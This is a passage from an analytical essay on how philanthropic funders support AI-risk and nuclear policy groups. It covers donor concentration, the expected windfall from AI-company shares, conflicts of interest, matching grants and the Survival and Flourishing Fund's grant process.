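Good Ventures did not publish a full list of these areas. Dustin Moskovitz wrote in an online discussion that details would give critics more to attack. He also said that grants used up his attention and reputation as well as his money. These are reasonable concerns for a donor, but they are not a judgement of the work's quality.

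That December, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said that, as he understood it, Good Ventures was not funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether digital minds could have feelings, outreach to school pupils, or several organisations from the rationalist community, a network of people interested in reasoning well that took up AI risk early. It had also stopped funding work on wild-animal and invertebrate welfare.

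For AI policy, the most important groups that Good Ventures would not fund were probably the Republican-leaning think tanks. Republicans won the White House and both houses of Congress that November, so the field's largest donor was avoiding many of the groups best placed to talk to the new government. Todd saw this as an opportunity for other donors, because their money would go further where Good Ventures would not fund.

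When a foundation cuts its budget by 5%, a grantee can lose 60% of its own. If a think tank gets $1.2 million of its $2 million budget from one donor and falls outside that donor's new limits, it loses most of its staff even though total spending on AI safety hardly changes. It may also struggle to persuade other donors that there is a problem, because they can see that the field as a whole is growing.

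Narrower limits are easier to reverse than a bankruptcy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was on Todd's list, and Moskovitz gave it $10 million in early 2026. Open Philanthropy's staff could also recommend excluded work to other donors.

### What other donors learn from an exit

The three withdrawals left grantees in very different positions.

| | MacArthur | FTX Future Fund | Good Ventures |
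|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Almost three years | None | Announced in June 2024, without a full public list |
| Money on the way out | About $30 million in final grants | Many pledges unpaid | The foundation could still honour its commitments |
| Risk to money already received | None | Claims for repayment | None |
| Stated or evident reason | No clear path to its goal | Bankruptcy | Limits on attention and reputation |

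The reason a funder leaves matters because other donors may treat its exit as evidence about its grantees. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that nuclear policy grants do a lot of good. She also thinks a large funder has a 20% chance of leaving if the grants do a lot of good, perhaps because it has a new president, and a 40% chance if they don't. When the funder leaves, she should lower her estimate to 33%. If she had put the 40% figure at 25% instead, her estimate would fall only to 44%. FTX's bankruptcy should leave her estimate at 50%, since FTX would have failed whatever its grantees were doing.

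Of the three exits, the MacArthur Foundation's was the easiest to interpret as a judgement on the work it had funded. The foundation published a critical evaluation at about the same time, and some people in effective altruism, a natural source of new donors, wondered whether the work had been a poor use of money. The foundation warned that the evaluation did not assess the wider field or grantees' efforts in general, and that using it that way would be "a misuse of this report".

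MacArthur's staff also tried to recruit other funders. According to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, Valerie Chang, who led the programme, said that the field had a strong record but had not attracted the attention it deserved from other major funders. Such praise is not very persuasive from a donor who is leaving. MacArthur might have helped more by publishing how it compared nuclear grants with its other options. If the comparison showed that the board thought nuclear grants were good but climate grants were better, a donor with no interest in climate could have ignored the decision to leave.

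A small group would do well to ask a departing donor for a frank letter about the group's work, because a new funder will want to know whether the group was one of the reasons the donor left, and only that donor can tell them.

### Renewal and lost expertise

Some people think a field can benefit when a large funder leaves. Toma, who has closed an organisation herself, described funders who keep a favourite grantee on "philanthropic life-support" for years, giving it enough to survive but too little to do well. She thought MacArthur's exit was a good moment for some groups to merge or wind down, and for new donors to change what the field worked on. Palfrey argued that a foundation can't respond to new problems or fund new people if it never ends programmes.

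The nuclear field did need renewal. The 2024 evaluation found that the same people had led it for decades and that newcomers struggled to get established. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) argues that donors had been leaving for 40 years and the field had done little to adapt. The number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994. Persbo and Seyle work for PAX sapiens, which helped to found the new consortium, so they had an interest in presenting it as a fresh start. But the long decline suggests that MacArthur's departure was a result of the field's problems as well as a cause of them.

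However, a loss of funding doesn't necessarily remove the weakest work. A few grantees told MacArthur's evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited money and poor working conditions. The $5.5 million for new voices was supposed to help these people, among others. Senior experts tend to have the reputations and contacts that attract the remaining money, so a shortage can leave a field smaller but no more open to change.

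Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank in Washington, objects in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* to the idea that donors should expect a breakthrough. He thought that nuclear danger needed constant management, and that each year without a nuclear war was a success for the donors who paid for that management. The MacArthur Foundation had supported his own work.

His test is too easy to pass, though he is right that people often undervalue prevention. Nuclear war is unlikely in any one year, so a donor can learn even less about her grants from a peaceful year than from the fate of a single bill. She would have to judge them by the quality of the work, as the 2020 evaluators tried to do.

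The better argument for patience is that experts take a long time to replace. If a specialist with 15 years' experience left the field in 2024 and a new donor hired a graduate in 2027, the graduate would not have the same experience until 2042. Keeping 20 such specialists for those three years would cost $9 million, at $150,000 a year each. That is a lot to pay if no government wants their advice, but the 2020 evaluation found that grantees succeeded most clearly when officials were already considering a decision and someone had a proposal ready.

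Nobody can time the moments when policy experts are needed to suit a foundation's strategy. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, just over two years after MacArthur's programme ended. That November the US, Russia and China held their first three-way summit, and Tierney's Center still had experts to comment on it.

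## A few donors, AI wealth and the independence of policy advice

The MacArthur Foundation provided roughly a third of the philanthropic money for nuclear policy, while one funder provides more than half of the money for work on AI risk. Manifund lists what 13 AI safety funders gave in 2025 and were likely to give in 2026, as of November 1.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
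| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |

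Coefficient Giving more than doubled its giving, but its share fell because the other funders' combined giving grew faster. A standard measure of concentration, one divided by the sum of the squared shares, gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. That number rose from 1.8 in 2025 to 3.0 in 2026.

Coefficient Giving's 2026 share is a rough guess. Manifund describes its $1 billion as money for all catastrophic risks, whereas Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving described it as money for AI. If $200 million of it went to other risks, the share would be 48%. By November, Manifund could identify only about $530 million of Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants, though Coefficient Giving publishes some grants late and others not at all. If it gave $600 million for the year and everyone else gave as much as forecast, its share would be 41%.

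The other forecasts may also be too high. Longview has taken down the page that stated its $200 million target, and the OpenAI Foundation's figure is an estimate. If Longview reached half its target and the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety, Coefficient Giving's share would be 67%.

The totals also count some money twice, for example when one funder pays another to make grants, although Manifund thinks this makes little difference. They leave out Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that has committed $500 million to a "people-centered" future for AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation. Its interests are broader than catastrophic risk, so only some of that money belongs in the comparison.

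The number of funders also doesn't show how much of the money comes from one fortune. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna is Coefficient Giving's main donor, is providing $29 million, or 46%, of SFF's main 2026 round. He also planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. If all of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion comes from the couple, they account for about 56% of the 2026 total.

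A group that Coefficient Giving has turned down may still get Moskovitz's money through SFF, whose evaluators may judge it differently. But if his fortune shrinks, both sources will probably shrink too.

Some organisations depend on a single donor more than others. BlueDot Impact, which trains people and makes small grants in AI safety and biosecurity, received a three-year core grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million in total, so the grant made up 36% of that. Coefficient Giving's full share is higher, because it has given BlueDot at least one other grant. A small biosecurity think tank may well depend on its largest donor more than BlueDot does, because fewer of the funders in the table work on pandemics.

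### Many donors with the same shares

Much of the field's new money will probably come from people who own part of an AI company. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, puts the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. These three sums total about $317 billion, all in the shares of two companies.

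Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in Smith's interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that American giving would probably rise by about $40 billion a year. His figure came from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the two companies' listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets and assumed that donors would spend 10% of this each year.

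That is fast. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, pointed out in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year, and that private foundations need to pay out only 5%. Berger, who was debating him, thought 10% was reasonable for these donors but that possible outcomes varied much more than a single figure suggests.

| Share spent each year | With $370 billion | If both companies lose half their value |
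|---|---|---|
| 10% | $37 billion | $18.5 billion |
| 5% | $18.5 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 1.5% | $5.6 billion | $2.8 billion |

Even the smallest of these figures would be a lot for policy groups. One per cent of $2.8 billion is $28 million, enough to run about 17 groups the size of the Center for AI Policy. But the money will arrive too late for some groups, because many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A group with five months of funding left in early December 2026 will run out in May, perhaps before a new donor has chosen an adviser.

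Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild-animal research, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. They learned this from the collapse of FTX, which Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) mentions. But a group whose ten donors all hold Anthropic shares still depends on a single company's share price.

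Suppose n donors each give the same amount on average, the standard deviation of each donor's yearly giving is σ as a share of that average, and the correlation between any two donors' giving is ρ. The standard deviation of their combined giving, as a share of its average, is then σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n). The table uses an invented σ of 40%.

| Number of donors | Variation if their fortunes are unrelated (ρ = 0) | Variation if they mostly move together (ρ = 0.8) |
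|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 18% | 37% |
| 20 | 9% | 36% |

Going from one donor to twenty cuts a director's funding risk by more than three quarters if the donors' fortunes are unrelated, but by about a tenth if they mostly move together. In the second case, no number of donors will get the risk below 35.8%. For a group with a budget of $1.5 million, a 37% fall in funding is $555,000, nearly enough to pay four advisers $150,000 each. Having more donors still protects the group against one of them losing interest, which is why many groups lose their funding.

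Anthropic's donation scheme adds to the exposure because the company matches employees' gifts of shares with more shares. For early employees, the match was three to one. If one of them gives $100,000 of shares on those terms, the receiving charity or account holds $400,000 of Anthropic stock. If the price halves before anyone sells, that stock is worth $200,000.

Austin Chen of Manifund has raised the possibility of a crash among his open questions about AI safety grantmaking. The loss of funding might matter less if AI shares fell because progress had stalled, since the danger would be less urgent and the field could manage with less money. But shares might also fall because of a serious accident, and then governments would want advice just as the advisers' donors had become poorer. Groups that work on pandemics and nuclear weapons would be exposed in either case. If they come to rely on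 AI fortunes, they could lose their staff when AI shares fall, even though the risks they work on stay the same.

Donors are already acting on the expected windfall. Reid (November 2026) explained in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures were speeding up their spending partly because they expected much more money from other funders. That commitment is for global health, but Berger advised anyone with money available now to speed up too, and said one aim was to build organisations able to absorb the later money. This makes sense if the later money comes. A policy group that doubles its staff in expectation of that money will be in trouble if it doesn't arrive, as nuclear groups found when FTX collapsed and Longview's expected budget disappeared.

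### Advice on AI companies, paid for from their shares

A think tank that advises Congress on regulating Anthropic may soon get much of its income from people who own Anthropic shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, a safety group that received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and that OpenAI brought in to analyse a breach of the software site Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026. The example fits the future better than the present, because the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, began with Facebook, although he was also an early investor in Anthropic.

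These ties go back to the start of the field. Campos and Schiff describe how Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. The field's donors, researchers and company founders have often known each other and shared a way of thinking, which some critics have called a "near-monoculture".

A group's direct interest in the price of its donors' shares is fairly small. Suppose a donor gives a think tank a fixed fraction of the value of her shares each year, currently $1 million, and the think tank helps to pass a safety law that cuts the share price by 5%. The think tank loses $50,000 a year. If the donor dislikes the law and stops giving, it loses the whole $1 million. So the think tank has far more reason to worry about her opinions than about the share price. Her opinions may depend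 on the share price, though, because if she has $10 million in shares, the same law costs her $500,000.

Dependence on a few donors can affect policy advice even if no donor makes threats. Analysts at nuclear think tanks admitted to avoiding topics their donors would dislike, and a director writing a renewal application can guess which reports would help. Donors probably have a larger effect earlier, when they choose whom to fund. If they prefer groups that want moderate rules, groups that want strict ones will stay small, even if every analyst in the field is sincere.

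A donor can also react openly to what a grantee says. Manifund reports that in October 2026 SFF withdrew a grant it had recommended to an individual researcher, citing public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The company that runs SFF's rounds has also said it does not want to recommend funding for work that would inflame public debate about AI. A funder is entitled to such standards, but "inflame" is vague, and a campaign group waiting for its next grant may avoid saying anything that could be seen as inflammatory.

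Money from the OpenAI Foundation would raise the problem most plainly, because the foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs its programme on AI resilience, which covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme, but it had not published a list of them by November. By late September it had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes and approved over $750 million in grant agreements.

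The foundation's goal of $1 billion in a year counts approved agreements, and recipients can't use that money to pay salaries until it arrives. The $1 billion is less than 1% of the value of the foundation's stake. Berger expects the foundation to become a private foundation eventually, and the usual 5% minimum payout would then require it to distribute about $6.5 billion a year. For now, few policy groups have to decide whether to accept its money, because the foundation has no application process for AI safety work.

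Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so a think tank that accepts nothing from for-profit organisations, such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would presumably count a grant from it as corporate money. A gift from an Anthropic employee would not count, although it might come from the same kind of share. Anthropic has said that it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. That addresses the suspicion that the fund would buy political influence, but it also means that one of the largest new pools of money can't pay for the work that is hardest to fund.

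### Critics who fear opposite things

Some effective altruists worry that Anthropic's staff will become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee Anthropic. They fear the field will end up slowing regulation and producing sensible papers that never threaten the company's business. The high bar Coefficient Giving set for lobbying groups fits this account, but a fear of clumsy campaigns would explain it just as well.

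There is evidence on the other side too. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's original donor, was an early investor in Anthropic, yet the measures he wants to promote include speed limits on AI, liability laws, committees with a veto and off-switches. Several of these would cost the company a lot. Licensing rules sometimes benefit an established company by hurting its smaller rivals more, but it is harder to believe that an off-switch would.

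The opposite complaint is that rich donors have manufactured the alarm about AI. Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made this argument using research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture. She documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors in effective altruism. She named Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. By her count, they had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI.

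The amount is plausible. Coefficient Giving alone gave $409 million in 2025, and Manifund's database has tracked $3.5 billion of AI safety grants. Weiss-Blatt is also right that the donors are few. But a lot of this money pays for technical research and training, and lobbying groups probably get only a small share. To show that the donors created the public's distrust, one would need evidence that people would trust AI more without them. One could start by comparing public opinion in countries where these groups spend heavily and countries where they spend almost nothing.

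The two complaints are partly about the same people. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic and both fund groups that want it regulated, so critics can describe them as protecting the industry or attacking it. The facts are at least as consistent with both men worrying about AI and thinking a careful company would help. Outsiders can't easily check such motives, and a congressional adviser who distrusts the donor may not try. According to Olson, the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, so some officials may refuse to meet a group's staff because of who funds it.

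Reich's objection, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that large-scale philanthropy uses private money to gain public influence. He thinks the danger is greatest when a donor tries to change policy. Berger sees large-scale philanthropy as closer to ordinary giving, in which people act on their own idea of a good world. He also argues that donors can pay for things that governments and markets neglect. He told Smith that philanthropy can build expertise in AI safety before governments are ready to regulate, and said of the AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

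Berger's point is strong for research, which officials can check and ignore. It is weaker for lobbying, where a legislator may hear from five groups without realising that one couple pays for most of them. Reich's own advice could make this worse by leaving fewer people to decide which policy groups survive. He recommended that new donors give through organisations like Coefficient Giving, because few rich people want to hire a large staff. But Berger expected well under half of the new money to follow his organisation's lead.

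### Giving the shares away

Coefficient Giving has tried to separate its policy grants from its financial interests. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies working on AI or biosecurity. On October 22, 2026, it announced that it and Good Ventures would by default donate their entire stake in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. It expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

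The policy removes the simplest conflict, because nobody at Coefficient Giving gets richer if such a company does well, but it does less about other conflicts. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient Giving has supported the charity for 15 years and made its largest grant to it in August 2026. Suppose Coefficient Giving plans to give the charity $200 million, and the charity then receives $50 million from selling donated shares. Coefficient Giving could cut its own grant to $150 million and spend the difference elsewhere, so its budget would still depend on how the companies did. To prevent this, it would have to grant the charity as much as it would have without the shares, which outsiders can't easily verify.

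The conflict can also be moral. If the charity held $200 million in AI shares and a new law reduced their value by 10%, it would lose $20 million. That would buy more than eight million bed nets at about $2.40 each, the average cost implied by the charity's published totals. A grantmaker who cares about malaria, as Coefficient Giving's staff do, might hesitate for that reason to pay a group to campaign for the law. Similarly, an Anthropic co-founder who intends to give away 80% of her shares has less selfish reason to want a high share price, but she may think a high price will save lives.

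The policy applies to companies that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures invest in, so it doesn't determine what happens to the older and probably much larger stake in Anthropic. A spokesperson has said that Moskovitz and Tuna moved that stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but Pollard reports that they have not disclosed which one. If that non-profit pays for AI policy work, the grantees' funding will still depend on Anthropic's share price. The couple could easily name the non-profit and say what it may fund, which would answer much of the criticism.

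### Refusing money and limiting any one donor

The Astralis Foundation is stricter than most funders about where its money comes from. According to Manifund, it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. It pools gifts from well over a dozen donors in several countries, and no single donor dominates.

Manifund's description of the rule mentions employees but not investors. A venture capitalist with a billion dollars of Anthropic stock could apparently give, while a junior engineer with $50,000 of it could not. Astralis's grantees may also take money from the people Astralis refuses, so the rule can't make them independent. Still, it gives a think tank one source of income that critics will find hard to attack, and at about $100 million in 2026, that source is large enough to matter. A funder with such a rule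 will have to turn away more money if Anthropic's employees become as generous as people expect.

Disclosure is an easier safeguard. 80,000 Hours states at the top of its guide to grantmaking that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder and that the guide's writer used to work there. Asterisk added a similar notice to its debate between Reich and Berger. Such notices let readers be suitably sceptical of what they read, but don't show them which articles were never written. A long core grant protects a writer's freedom better, provided the donor can't cancel it. If a think tank offends its main donor early in a three-year grant, it has over two years to find another.

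A single group can also cap the share of its income that comes from any one donor, but the field as a whole can't do this yet. If every group set the cap at 25%, each would need three dollars from other donors for every dollar from Coefficient Giving. The other funders expect to give $852 million in 2026, so the groups could accept at most $284 million of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion. They would have to turn down the other $716 million, and most of the people paid with that money would lose their jobs. Unless other donors give more, a group that diversifies is mostly taking money that another group would have received.

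A think tank outside the US may be able to cover its core costs without American money. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has its baseline costs covered for five years by seed funding from the Tanka Foundation and the Dreamery Foundation, which is connected with CFG's co-founder Steven Schuurman. CFG also accepts money for particular programmes from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, among others.

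CFG therefore takes American money but depends on it less than its list of donors might suggest. If an American funder objected to one of its reports, CFG could lose a programme and still cover its running costs. It is more exposed to its founding donors, one of which, the Dreamery Foundation, has backed pro-climate and pro-European parties. But the founding donors have promised to cover five years of baseline costs, which gives CFG's staff more room to disagree with them than a grant renewed each year would.

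## How funders have tried to close the gap

The founders of the Centre for Future Generations promised it five years of running costs, but few donors do this for a think tank. Funders of work on catastrophic risk have more often changed parts of the usual grant, such as how long it lasts, who else must contribute, how they choose recipients and how fast the money arrives. These changes help a lot with some of a director's problems but hardly at all with others.

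### Three years of core support with a match

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a British think tank that works on extreme risks, including those from AI and pandemics. Its largest known grant dates from August 2024. According to Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, the funder recommended £4 million over three years for general support. It also gave the Centre an incentive to find other donors by promising to match what they gave, pound for pound, up to £3 million.

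The £4 million comes to about £1.3 million a year, which the Centre can spend on salaries, rent or an accountant. Open Philanthropy also matches the first £3 million the Centre raises, pound for pound. If the Centre raises £x million within that limit, Open Philanthropy pays £(4 + x) million out of a total of £(4 + 2x) million.

| Raised from other donors | Paid by Open Philanthropy | Total | Open Philanthropy's share |
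|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £4 million | £4 million | 100% |
| £1 million | £5 million | £6 million | 83% |
| £3 million | £7 million | £10 million | 70% |
| £7 million | £7 million | £14 million | 50% |

For any given amount raised, the match gives the Centre more money but also makes it more dependent on Open Philanthropy. If the Centre raised £3 million, Open Philanthropy would supply 70% of the total with the match, compared with 57% (£4 million out of £7 million) without it. The match reduces the Centre's dependence only if it prompts enough extra giving. For example, if the Centre would have raised only £1 million without the match, Open Philanthropy's share would have been 80%. If donors give £3 million because of the match, that share falls to 70%.

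The length of the grant probably matters more to the staff than the match. If a funder takes five months to decide and staff need two months' notice, a group on a one-year grant has to reapply after five months, while a group on a three-year grant has 29 months. If the Centre's three years began in August 2024, it would need to apply for its next grant in January 2027, so even this unusually generous arrangement is already close to renewal.

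Multi-year grants can be small. Open Philanthropy also recommended $450,000 over three years for the running costs of Brown University's Pandemic Center. That is $150,000 a year, roughly the cost of one policy adviser, but it lets the center offer someone a three-year contract.

### Whether matches bring in new money

A match works as intended if donors give money they would otherwise have spent on themselves. If they would have given the same amount anyway, the match changes only how much the funder pays. If they move a donation from another think tank, the matched group gets more money, but total donations to the field don't increase.

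In 2023, Open Philanthropy tried matching on a larger scale with two grantmaking funds run by EA Funds, part of the effective altruism movement. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund with a match. For six months, it would give $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund. One aim was to make the funds less dependent on Open Philanthropy's opinion of them, so it refused to match gifts from the field's other very large funders.

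*EA Funds organisational update* also forecast what each fund would receive from other donors, based on the previous few months.

| Fund | Forecast donations over six months | Donations implied by the match used by December 21 | Match used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | $720,000 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million (all of it) |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $402,000 | $650,000 | $1.3 million |

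Both funds beat their forecasts with more than a month to go, which is encouraging. But nobody can say how much they would have raised without a match, because December is a good month for donations and the funds were also appealing publicly about large shortfalls.

A match can also hurt a group that is worse at raising money. Both funds had the same offer, but by late December one had earned $2.2 million more from it than the other. A fixed grant would have let both plan their spending from the start. The match was also not simply extra money for the field, because Open Philanthropy said it would probably have spent the sum on other grants.

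Donors attracted by a match may not stay, either. The Long-Term Future Fund used all of its match in 2023, but its grants fell from $5–6 million a year through 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025, according to Manifund. Some of that fall may be due to incomplete records or to managers having less time, but the figures provide no evidence that the match built a lasting group of donors.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added matching in 2025. Applicants could ask for some or all of their award as a matching pledge, and they chose the rate and deadline. *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* lists the programme's aims, which include diversifying the field's funding and having SFF defer partly to other donors on how much a group should receive.

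SFF made 29 matching pledges in its 2025 round, worth $8.83 million, or about a quarter of the money it recommended. At the rates the groups chose, they would have to raise about $15.4 million from other donors to collect the full $8.83 million. Four groups account for $9.1 million of that $15.4 million because they chose the lowest rate, at which SFF adds 25 cents to each outside dollar. GovAI, one of the four, has to raise almost $2.8 million to collect $696,000.

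Choosing a low rate could improve an applicant's evaluation, because SFF's algorithm gave credit for the outside money the applicant would need to raise. The rule favours groups that already expect large donations. If GovAI was going to raise $2.8 million anyway, it gave up very little by agreeing to the condition, and SFF's pledge attracted no additional donations. A small group that needs SFF's money because it has no other donors can't make the same offer.

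A pledge is also a poor basis for hiring. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) won $572,000, but $300,000 of it depended on raising the same amount by June 30, 2026. Until those donations arrived, a cautious director would have planned salaries around the other $272,000.

### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

SFF chooses its grantees with a procedure it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". Evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and an algorithm calculates the grants from these estimates.

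Suppose an evaluator has $300,000 to distribute between a think tank and a lobbying group. She thinks the think tank's first dollar would do 10 units of good, and that the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $500,000. She thinks the lobbying group's first dollar would do 6 units, falling steadily to zero at $300,000. The algorithm gives each dollar to the group where she thinks it would do the most good. The think tank therefore gets the first $200,000, after which its next dollar is also worth 6 units. The two groups then share the remaining $100,000 equally, so the think tank ends up with $250,000 and the lobbying group with $50,000.

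With several evaluators, the algorithm allocates a little of each one's money in turn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Suppose a second evaluator also has $300,000, thinks the think tank is useless, and values the lobbying group's first dollar at 10 units, with the value of each further dollar falling to zero at $500,000. By the time the think tank has its first $200,000, the second evaluator has given the lobbying group $200,000 as well. The lobbying group's next dollar is now worth only 2 units to the first evaluator, so she gives all her money to the think tank, and each group ends up with $300,000.

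The donor uses similar curves to decide how much money each evaluator controls. In 2025 Jaan Tallinn stated how much he valued deferring to each of 12 evaluators, and he could adjust the final grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also added a simulated evaluator based on the average of everyone's curves.

The main attraction for a policy group is that it needs only one enthusiastic evaluator with enough money. For example, The Future Society, which works on AI governance, won $336,000 in 2025, all of it from evaluators in one of the round's three tracks. Under majority voting it might well have received nothing. Needing only one supporter is an advantage in a field where several funders may ask the same few insiders for advice.

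The disadvantage is that a group's income depends heavily on who evaluates it that year. The AI Policy Institute received $142,000 in the 2024 round and $1.635 million in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's award fell from $1.62 million to $772,000. The groups' needs and performance may also have changed, but a director could hardly have predicted either award when deciding whether to renew someone's contract.

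The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) estimates of how much it will give don help applicants much with planning. None of its main rounds from 2019 to 2026 gave less than the figure or range announced beforehand, and most gave more, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the later results. In 2025 SFF recommended $34.33 million after estimating $10–20 million, and in 2026 it recommended $63.13 million after estimating $14–28 million. Applicants can reasonably expect the next total to exceed the estimate, but they can't infer much about their own share from that.

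### How much core support policy groups get

By a fairly narrow count, 20 of the 88 awards on SFF's 2025 list went to organisations or teams that mainly do policy research or advocacy. All 20 were for general support. Eleven went directly to the organisation, six went through a sponsor or another charity, and three were for teams inside larger institutions, such as RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

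None of the 20 awards has a stated length, so each lasts until the recipient has spent it. The median award was $434,000, enough to employ just under three advisers for a year at $150,000 each. AIPI received the largest, which would cover only five months of its 2026 budget. About 16% of the $10.8 million total was in matching pledges, which some recipients may never have collected in full.

SFF has done much to make funding more flexible, but not more predictable. A director can spend its grants on rent or a finance manager's salary, which many foundations still make difficult. But SFF now runs one main round a year and doesn't promise grantees money in the next, so she can't use an award to offer anyone a three-year job unless she saves part of it.

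One argument for SFF's approach is that a fund that makes no long-term commitments can move its money quickly when a better group appears, and in AI policy the best use of money may change a lot in a year. But the groups then have to manage the risk of losing funding themselves, by holding reserves or keeping their staff on short contracts.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also helps the groups it can't fully fund. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the evaluators' recommendations for spending beyond what Tallinn gave. Another donor can use these instead of asking the same groups to fill in new forms. Publishing them costs little, though the donor still has to trust SFF's evaluators.

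### What went wrong in 2026

The 2026 main round led to 115 recommended grants, averaging about $549,000 each, up from $390,000 in 2025. Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that organises the rounds, admitted in September that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty", delayed decisions and angered some evaluators. SFC also refused to handle some grants that evaluators had recommended.

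Part of the confusion concerned a new panel of nine outside organisations, which SFC asked for opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose effects were in dispute. These opinions were only advisory, but SFC had told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) attributes this error to a misunderstanding within the company, for which Ashkie took responsibility.

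SFC asks a panel of people who work in the field whether a proposal might do harm, which makes sense. But three of the four panel members it has named won SFF grants in 2025, so organisations were judging groups that compete with them for money. SFC shares each member's opinion only with its own staff and the donors, so a group that loses a grant this way can't find out whether a rival objected or respond to the objection.

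Under the S-process, one enthusiast is supposed to be enough for a group to get funded, but SFC's power to refuse makes this less certain for controversial groups. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical account by an evaluator from the 2026 round, reports that some of the new eligibility rules were meant to exclude a large share of advocacy projects. Lobbying groups already have fewer possible donors, so rules that change during a round could hurt them most.

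The evaluator also complained about time and skill. SFC had asked for about 30 hours of work, but the evaluator wrote that the required tasks alone took much more. Evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals and form opinions on at least 50, which in 30 hours would have left at most 36 minutes for each of the 50. The evaluator also wrote that nobody was responsible for following a group from one year to the next.

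Some evaluators also drew curves that didn't match their views. One experienced evaluator's curves initially showed that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. For a group like AIPI, with a budget of $3.87 million, a mistake like that could remove several months of salaries without anyone deciding that the group deserved less. Another evaluator noticed this mistake and got it changed, but thought most such errors were harder to spot (*SFF is very suboptimal*). Evaluators also paid too little attention to how soon applicants would run out of money, partly because the software didn't show it prominently.

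Someone on SFF's side replied that the software did let evaluators divide up the proposals, and that a shorter application form would attract more careless applications. Another evaluator from the same round agreed with the criticisms. The critic still thought SFF's decisions were probably more than half as good as those of a better system with the same budget, and that the fund did much more good than harm. The problems seem fixable, but they affect evaluators less than they affect a group that waits five months for money to pay its staff.

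### Advances on a later grant

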